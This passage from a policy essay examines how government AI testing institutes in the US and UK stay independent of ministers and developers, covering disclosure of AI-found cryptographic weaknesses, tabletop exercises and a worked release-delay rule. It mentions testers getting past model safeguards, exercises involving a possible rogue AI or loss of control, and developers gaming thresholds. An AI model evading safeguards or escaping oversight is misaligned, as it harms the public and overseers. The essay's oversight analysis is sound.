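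These are good reasons to keep the debate private, but they don't justify hiding the conclusion for months. Minutes can give the range of opinion without naming who held which view. The September advice is some evidence that publication doesn't make advisers timid. By then SAGE's members knew their minutes would be published, and they still offered ministers a measure that the government plainly didn't want. But this is only one case, and nobody knows what they might have said if they had expected the minutes to stay secret permanently.

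Publishing advisers' names lets readers check for conflicts of interest, but a scientist who receives threats has a good reason to stay anonymous. The best compromise is to publish names by default and let an official outside the advisory group approve exceptions.

### CAISSI and the White House

The American centre, by contrast, stopped publishing its evaluations in 2026. It had previously published some of them, including detailed reports on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Congress began asking in August why it had stopped, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

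In April the centre's director lost the job within days of getting it. The next director resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent body, has also been its acting director. An official with two jobs has less time to read an alarming result the night before a launch, or to defend it in a meeting where everyone else wants the launch to go ahead.

The Associated Press also reported in November that the government had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who did not want to be named. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar report from The Information, a news website, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the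 national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, though neither account gives an example. An informal arrangement makes such interference hard to detect because it may leave no record of what the testers first concluded. Cairncross's office also has its own policies to protect. In September, it asked companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

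Others argue that the centre needs the support of powerful officials. Its budget of $10 million a year would pay for 25 specialists if each costs $400,000 with salary, computers and overheads, and they have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and foreign models. Officials close to the president could get the centre more money and draw more attention to its results. Coordination is also a fair concern, since a correct warning is useless if it is held up for a week in the Commerce Department. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may still be reasonable, but a company that helps a tester get its budget gains some influence over the tester.

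The argument for closeness is a good reason to let the testers brief the White House directly, but not a reason for them to stop publishing. SAGE's co-chairs briefed the prime minister in person while the government published SAGE's minutes. If CAISI's budget rises and it publishes reports again, its move towards the White House will look worthwhile. So far, the public evidence shows that the reports have stopped but doesn't show a larger budget.

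Partial publication can mislead readers more than publishing nothing. Suppose an institute tests 50 models and finds serious problems in 10. It publishes 36 of the 40 reassuring reports but only 3 of the 10 worrying ones. Readers then see problems in 3 of 39 models, or 8%, when the true share is 20%, even if every published report is accurate. An institute can prevent this mistake by publishing a complete list of its evaluations, including those whose results it can't release.

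### AISI and the companies it tests

Britain's AISI still publishes, and it has become more open. In May 2024 it reported test results for five models but identified them only by colours. By 2026 it was naming the models and describing what had gone wrong in its own tests, including the router error in Zero Energy. It has also published results that were probably unwelcome to companies, such as that its testers had got around the safeguards of every system they tried. This is decent evidence of independence, though readers can't see what AISI left out.

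AISI is part of the government, so ministers can redirect it without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Ministers may have good reasons for both decisions, but AISI's staff know that a government that wants a company's investment and technology has a reason to hope for reassuring test results.

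The institute also relies on companies' goodwill for early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it do more work that doesn't need such access, such as research on tracing what AI agents do. This would make it less vulnerable to companies withdrawing access in retaliation. They also suggest that AISI help British testing firms win business. This could create a new conflict of interest, because an institute that promotes an industry may be slow to report that the industry's tests don't work.

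After a release, AISI can also buy the product as an ordinary customer, as American car-safety officials do. The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with the US government's crash tests, whose results are public. AISI can't learn about the version without safeguards by testing a purchased model, but it doesn't need the company's cooperation, and it can find out whether the company gave testers a different model from the one it sells.

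Staff move between government testing institutes and the AI developers whose models they test. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI. In the US, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. None of these moves is improper, and an institute that refused to hire from developers would have few people who understand how the models work. AISI also pays less than the private sector, so some of its staff will expect to work for a developer later. A tester with a job offer from OpenAI may, without noticing, judge its model a little too leniently or a rival's too harshly.

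Anthropic also helps fund the Alignment Project, which AISI runs to support research on making AI systems do what people intend. The sums are small compared with AISI's own budget, and the money pays outside researchers, but it would still be cleaner if a body that doesn't test Anthropic's models collected it.

### A finding too dangerous to publish

In December 2026 the American government and two AI companies had to warn the public that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without explaining what the weaknesses were. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately and promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026).

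The warning had come out in pieces over the previous week, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, recount.

| Date | What the public heard |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic describes a theoretical attack on new standards designed to resist quantum computers; outside cryptographers call it impractical |
| 2 December | The NSA calls for an immediate speed-up in replacing encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies |
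| 2 December | The NSA and two other bodies say there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research |
| 5 December | The companies say the secret weaknesses don't affect the new standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's published attack |

Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and the shares of security companies rose sharply. Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that nobody had said which current standards were affected, or whether the findings weakened them or broke them completely. Without these details, rumours spread, including fears that banks were days from being exposed.

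The two official messages of 2 December sounded contradictory, but both could be true. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this situation. Organisations are already late if:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break the current encryption. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years and the replacement takes 3. An attacker can copy the encrypted records now and read them once the encryption is broken, so the hospital has a problem if that happens within the next 13 years. The government could have published this reasoning on the first day without revealing anything about the weaknesses. "Start now, because the replacement takes years and attackers can store what they steal" is much clearer than two statements that use "immediate"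 in different ways.

The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, which was reasonable because the affected systems are in use. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two attacks in detail, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected deployed systems. Whether a system is in use is a sensible basis for deciding whether to publish an attack in full, but it doesn't settle how much to disclose about systems people rely on.

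Naming the affected standards would have helped banks decide what to replace first, but it would also have told attackers where to look. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third group may soon do the same, and secrecy probably protects systems for only a limited time. The companies said they would finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. A good compromise would be to tell the operators of critical systems privately now and set a date for naming the standards publicly.

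### Who could check the warning?

Every party that knew the details had an interest in how the public understood them. The companies benefit if people think their models are powerful, and their statement argued against slowing cryptography research. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, so it can gain from a weakness that stays secret. This conflict damaged trust in 2013, when leaked documents suggested that the agency had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had approved as a standard. NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

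Accounts of the pause differ. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises the newspaper's report that the agency asked for a pause and wanted to confine further work to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had asked for a pause, that it was unclear whether every company had complied, and that officials feared China might steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency disputed the reports on 8 December.

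VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of how the government and the companies had handled encryption. If he is right, a request from the NSA may not feel voluntary to a company that needs its next model to pass the same agency's review. Outsiders can't tell whether the advice behind those decisions was sound, because they haven't seen the tests or the reasons.

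Outside experts could check a finding like this without seeing the method. For an attack that works in practice, they could create a new key, give the company only the public half and ask for the private half. The private half can't be guessed, so returning it would prove the company's claim. A weakness that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to demonstrate. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a machine-checked proof can help, but experts often still have to check whether the theorem states what people think it does. A few cryptographers with security clearance and no ties to either company could do this in days. They could then publish one sentence saying whether they agree with the government's advice.

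### Remedies

The main proposals each deal with only some of the pressures on an institute.

| Remedy | Reduces dependence on | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors from federally funded research centres | Companies | The centres rely on government money |
| Delayed publication | Ministers and companies | Does nothing before the decision |
| Published methods, secret results | Ministers and companies | Outsiders can't check the result itself |
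| Conflict registers | Companies and colleagues | People may disclose a conflict and still act on it |
| Fixed terms for directors | Ministers | No help against a small budget |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes the first remedy for the NSA's classified assessments. It would have research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute assess models too. The US government funds these centres and restricts their other work, so they don't need developers' money and have no stake in which models the NSA designates. They already have secure buildings and specialist staff. The Federation admits that adding an assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services.

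FedRAMP approvals have often taken many months. To avoid similar delays, the assessors would need to start when the NSA does and work alongside it. The proposal is also flawed because it asks the Department of Defense to choose the centres. The NSA belongs to that department, so the assessors would be checking part of their own sponsor. The cybersecurity research centre that NIST sponsors, run by the non-profit MITRE, might be a better choice.

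Delayed publication has the best record. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In 2019 the team reported that makers had fixed more than 95% of the flaws before the deadline. The deadline works because the team doesn't need anyone's permission to publish. An AI institute could likewise publish each evaluation after 90 days unless someone outside the institute agrees in writing to an extension. Replacing a cryptographic standard takes longer than fixing a program, so some extensions would be justified, but each should have its own end date.

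An institute that keeps a result secret can still publish how it ran the test, which version of the model it tested and who reviewed the work. To be able to prove later that nobody changed the finding, it can put the sealed report through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and publish the string. When the report comes out, anyone can run it through the same function and check that the strings match, because changing even one word would produce a different string. The institute should also number its reports, since otherwise it could seal three versions and later release the mildest. Security researchers have long used this method to prove when they knew something. It takes seconds and costs nothing, but there is no evidence yet on whether it would discourage officials from altering AI evaluations.

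The evidence for conflict registers is weaker than their popularity suggests. SAGE's participants got a public register of interests late in 2020, after newspapers reported that Vallance owned about £600,000 of shares in GlaxoSmithKline, a vaccine maker where he had been head of research. The government said he had no part in commercial decisions about vaccines. A register lets people raise such concerns earlier, but disclosure can make advice more biased. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who kept it secret, and the participants didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A register should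 therefore come with a rule that bars people with a serious conflict from working on the test. Institutes need to decide how to handle such cases in advance, because the conflicted specialist may be the only one available the night before a launch.

Fixed terms protect directors only if governments respect them. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, found that in developing countries the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation better than the banks' legal independence did. Central banks are very different from testing institutes, but the result is a reason to worry more about CAISSI's turnover than about its formal status. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US labour statistics agency, hours after a weak jobs report, although she was less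 than halfway through a four-year term. A term for CAISSI's director would need a law that limits the grounds for dismissal, and courts willing to enforce it. Appointing a permanent director would be quicker and would at least give the testers someone whose only job is to run the centre.

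## Preparing before the call, with a worked example

An institute can do much of the work for an urgent answer before anyone asks the question. It can line up experts, draft the parts of its advice that are unlikely to change, and agree with ministers which results would call for action. That agreement also protects the institute's independence, because ministers will find it harder to dismiss an alarming result if they have already agreed what would count as alarming.

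### Experts on call and advice in draft

Under the UK government's guidance on SAGE, departments should consider the likely participants for each known risk in advance. If an emergency may involve secret intelligence, some of those people should already have a high security clearance, because getting one takes time. The Cabinet Office says that SAGE's register of experts must stay small enough to use in a crisis, and that organisers can't rely on it alone because possible emergencies vary so widely.

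In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose an American version for AI, a "National AI Reserve Corps" of experts whom the government would vet and clear in advance and could hire temporarily at short notice. A rapid assessment council would call on them when an incident crossed a set severity level.

Paying forty experts a retainer of £5,000 a year each to be available would cost £200,000, well under 1% of AISI's budget, plus a daily fee when they work. The roster should have at least two people for each subject and a record of their conflicts of interest, because the best specialist may be on a plane or may have just accepted a job with the developer. It should also be large enough for two emergencies at once, since an AI institute could easily face a release and an incident in the same week. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) criticised British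 plans because they treat each crisis separately.

Advisers can write some of the advice early too. Britain's chief medical officers have already published the health advice they would give during a national power cut.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), Hallett found that Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy described what officials could expect in a severe outbreak but not what they could do about it. She called for a strategy that sets out the possible measures, with their costs, benefits and side effects, and leaves the choice to governments. The Treasury had no plan for keeping people at home. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew, no Western treasury had one.

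Catherine Little of the Treasury reasonably objected that her department lacked the resources to write detailed plans for every contingency. Vallance also thought it impossible to keep "highly specific responses in the back pocket" for everything, and preferred general capabilities that help in many emergencies. Hallett accepted that a prescriptive plan would have been of limited use.

An AI institute can meet this objection by drafting the options in advance and leaving the findings blank. Ministers will consider the same few options at almost every release, such as asking the developer to wait, limiting the first users to trusted organisations, or warning the operators of critical systems. The institute could write a page on each option, explaining who can order it, how quickly it works, what it costs and how to reverse it. When the call comes, the advisers only have to add what they know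 about the model.

Researchers can prepare studies in the same way. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* include "hibernated" studies, which researchers design before a pandemic and start when one begins. An AI institute could design a trial of how much a model helps novices with laboratory work, get ethical approval and recruit participants, then start the trial when a model is worrying enough to justify it.

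### Thresholds, a recipient and a challenger

A threshold is a result or event that ministers have agreed should trigger a particular step. A progress report from the UK Government (2025) describes internal plans for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for moving to a response led by the Cabinet Office. For AI, Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

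Advice also needs a named recipient with the authority to act, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Otherwise it may wait for days, as OpenAI's Medicare notice did. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials. The council would send its assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or alert the president. Having a single recipient makes it clear who has to act, but that person could also bury a warning, so the institute should send a copy to a second office.

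Someone who didn't write the draft should then look for its weakest point. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) records that Hallett recommended red teams, groups that challenge plans and advice, with members from outside government. The UK government agreed that red teams were effective but did not commit to bringing in outsiders, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The government planned a pilot for autumn 2025 and a broader service, led by the Government Office for Science, for autumn 2026.

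Instead of a whole team, one tester from another project could spend an hour asking what would have to be true for an urgent note's main finding to be wrong. If the writers can't answer an objection, they should include it in the note.

When SAGE stands down, its organisers are supposed to review its performance and name the people responsible for making each improvement. An AI institute should do the same after every urgent request, even those that ended well, since the good outcome may have been luck.

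### What exercises found, and what happened next

Exercises can reveal gaps in these preparations, but governments have often been slow to fill them. In 2016 Britain ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a flu pandemic. The final report judged the country's preparedness "not currently sufficient" for a severe one. Peters, in *Lloyd*, reports evidence to the Covid-19 inquiry that central government kept the lessons secret from local government. The government did not update its 2011 pandemic strategy and virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024) summarises Hallett's finding that the government had not fully learned from past exercises.

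Exercise Pegasus followed in autumn 2025. Participants responded to an invented enterovirus from a fictional island on three days spread across six weeks, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). This time the UK Government used early findings within months, in the *Pandemic preparedness strategy* that replaced the 2011 strategy in March 2026. But it scheduled the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the exercise ended. If the report on an AI exercise took that long, its lessons would concern models that developers had already replaced.

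AI exercises have been much smaller. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise run four times for RAND. The players acted as the US president's top security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible, and the players' preferred responses were incompatible. If it was China, they wanted to deter or pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to contain it.

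The players therefore asked for a way to identify attackers quickly, specialists who could analyse an AI model at short notice, and a response plan written beforehand. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The demand to identify the attacker quickly arose partly because the scenario hid who it was in the first half. Also, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials. A wrong guess would have led to the opposite of the right response, which is a more useful finding because it gives advisers a strong reason to report every plausible culprit.

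*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model backed by the officials' own government. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to test the model, so they had to rely on the developer's account of the risk. Then a rival released an equally capable open-weight model, so influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped. The officials found specific instructions for the most exposed organisations more useful than a general warning or no warning.

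AISI helped develop these exercises and has an interest in the conclusion that governments need independent testers. But the Medicare case supports that conclusion, because Australia learned of the intrusion from the company whose agent was responsible.

Some lessons have led to action. SecurityWeek reported that CISA planned to turn the results of the US government's first AI incident exercise, in 2024, into a playbook for sharing information, and CISA published it in January 2025. However, the European officials lacked the kind of thresholds that Somani and colleagues had found missing a year earlier. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, states the problem in a heading: "Response capacity exists on paper only".

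Exercises could also test the advice itself. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation in which players had only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Organisers of such a game could ask players what probability they inferred from each briefing, then compare their answers with what the briefers meant.

### An invented case: ten days' notice

At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a fictional developer called Larkfield tells an AI institute that it will release a new model in ten days. Larkfield will run the model on its own computers. The minister wants to know whether to ask for a 30-day delay, which would give hospitals time to update a remote-access program that many of them use.

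The minister and the institute have already agreed on a rule for such questions. The government should ask for a delay if:

p × L > C

Here p is the chance of harm that the delay would prevent, L is the loss if that harm happens, and C is the loss from the delay itself. The harm is an attack in which criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's network for at least a day. The minister considers such an attack 20 times as bad as a 30-day delay, so L = 20 and C = 1. A delay is worthwhile if p is above 1/20, or 5%.

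The advisers supply p, and ministers are responsible for L and C, which depend on how ministers weigh a closed hospital against a delayed product. Doctors and economists can help estimate L and C, but they need to consider both, which the Treasury did not do with the circuit breaker.

The institute sends three notes.

| | Monday, 11 a.m. (after two hours) | Tuesday, 9 a.m. (after one day) | Next Monday, 9 a.m. (after seven days) |
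|---|---|---|---|
| What is known | Larkfield reports much better hacking scores than for its last model. We have not tested it. | Without safeguards, the model took over our simulated hospital network in 4 of 10 runs. The last model never did. | With safeguards on, all 60 of our attempts to misuse the model failed. Two-thirds of hospitals have updated the program. |
| Likelihood (p) | 3–15%, best estimate 7% | 4–15%, best estimate 8% | 1–4%, best estimate 2% |
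| Confidence in the evidence | Low, because it all comes from Larkfield | Medium on the model's ability, low on its safeguards | Medium, because we had only five days to attack the safeguards |
| Dissent | One of five experts says 25%, because users got past the last model's safeguards within a day | The same expert says 20% | The same expert says 6%, because criminals can try far more than 60 times |
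| Next update | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Next Monday, 9 a.m., or at once if we get past the safeguards | Thursday, 9 a.m., or at once if Larkfield changes the model |

The first estimate ranges from below the 5% threshold to above it. At 3%, p × L is 0.6, which is less than the cost of the delay, and at 15% it is 3, which is more. If the minister had to decide that morning, the best estimate of 7% would favour a delay, because 0.07 × 20 = 1.4. But the release is still ten days away, and tests could change the answer.

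The institute can estimate what the tests are worth. Suppose they are equally likely to move the best estimate to 2% or 12%. At 2%, the minister would accept the release, with an expected loss of 0.4. At 12%, the minister would ask for the delay, with a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.7, compared with 1 if the minister asks for the delay straight away. If the delay would cost £20 million, the tests save £6 million on average (0.3 × £20 million), far more than a week of the testers' time would cost.

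By the second Monday the whole range is below the threshold, since even at 4%, p × L is 0.8. Another week of tests might move the best estimate to 1% or 3%, but the minister would make the same decision either way, so the institute has no reason to ask for more time.

The dissenting expert's 6% is still above the threshold. The minister shouldn't let one expert in five settle the matter, but can ask what would change that expert's mind. The answer might be 300 more attempts before Thursday. The minister could also ask Larkfield to block requests about the remote-access program until the remaining hospitals have updated it, which would cost much less than a delay.

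### Where the rule can mislead

A common mistake is to use the total chance of harm as p. If hospitals face a 10% chance of such an attack without the delay, and still face an 8% chance with it because criminals can use other models, then p is the difference, 2%.

Ministers may also disagree about L. The advisers can't settle this, but they can show whether it matters. The table uses the final estimate of 1–4%.

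| Loss compared with the cost of delay | Threshold | What the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | Accept the release |
| 20 times | 5% | Accept the release |
| 50 times | 2% | Test further, because the range straddles the threshold |
| 200 times | 0.5% | Ask for a delay |

Some people would put no limit on the loss from a catastrophe such as human extinction. Under the rule, ministers would then delay however small p is, and delay again when that delay ends. If waiting also carries a tiny chance of catastrophe, for example because a less careful rival could take the lead, the rule can't settle the choice, because both sides of the comparison are unlimited. Ministers can avoid these problems by stating the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept. That is still a value judgement, but others can see and dispute it.

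A poor estimate of p is harder to notice. Suppose the advisers' best estimate is 2%, but there is a one in five chance that they have missed something important and the true figure is 20%. The average is then 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, which is above the threshold. Advisers should check how often the true answer has fallen outside the ranges they gave in the past. Until a new team has such a record, ministers should be wary of its narrow ranges.

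The rule also needs different numbers for open weights. The minister chose L = 20 on the assumption that Larkfield would withdraw the model after the first attack. If Larkfield published the weights, it could never withdraw the model, and criminals could keep using it against other hospitals. If this made the loss four times as large, L would be 80 and the threshold would fall to 1.25%. The threshold would then be within the estimated range of 1–4% again, so another week of tests could be worthwhile.

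### Gaming and outdated thresholds

A developer that knows a threshold can aim just below it, for example by releasing a large improvement in several small steps. The institute can make this harder by keeping its test tasks secret and basing the threshold on the chance of harm instead of a test score. Officials can cheat too, by pressing advisers to write 4% instead of 6%, or by changing L after seeing p. Ministers should therefore sign and date their values for L and C before testing starts.

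Thresholds also go out of date. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, models will pass a threshold set at four times today's level in less than ten months. Defences improve as well, so a result that is alarming in January may matter less by December. The 2011 pandemic strategy went without an update for almost a decade, so it's unwise to rely on someone noticing that a threshold is outdated. Each threshold should expire after six months unless ministers renew it.

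These objections are strongest against a threshold that triggers a delay automatically. They are much weaker if crossing the threshold only leads the institute to call in its experts, alert the named recipient and run more tests, because a false alarm then wastes only a few days of work. Without any threshold, officials may spend the first hours arguing about whether they have a crisis, as they did in the European exercises. The minister should still decide whether to ask for a delay, but should have to explain in writing any decision that goes against the agreed rule.
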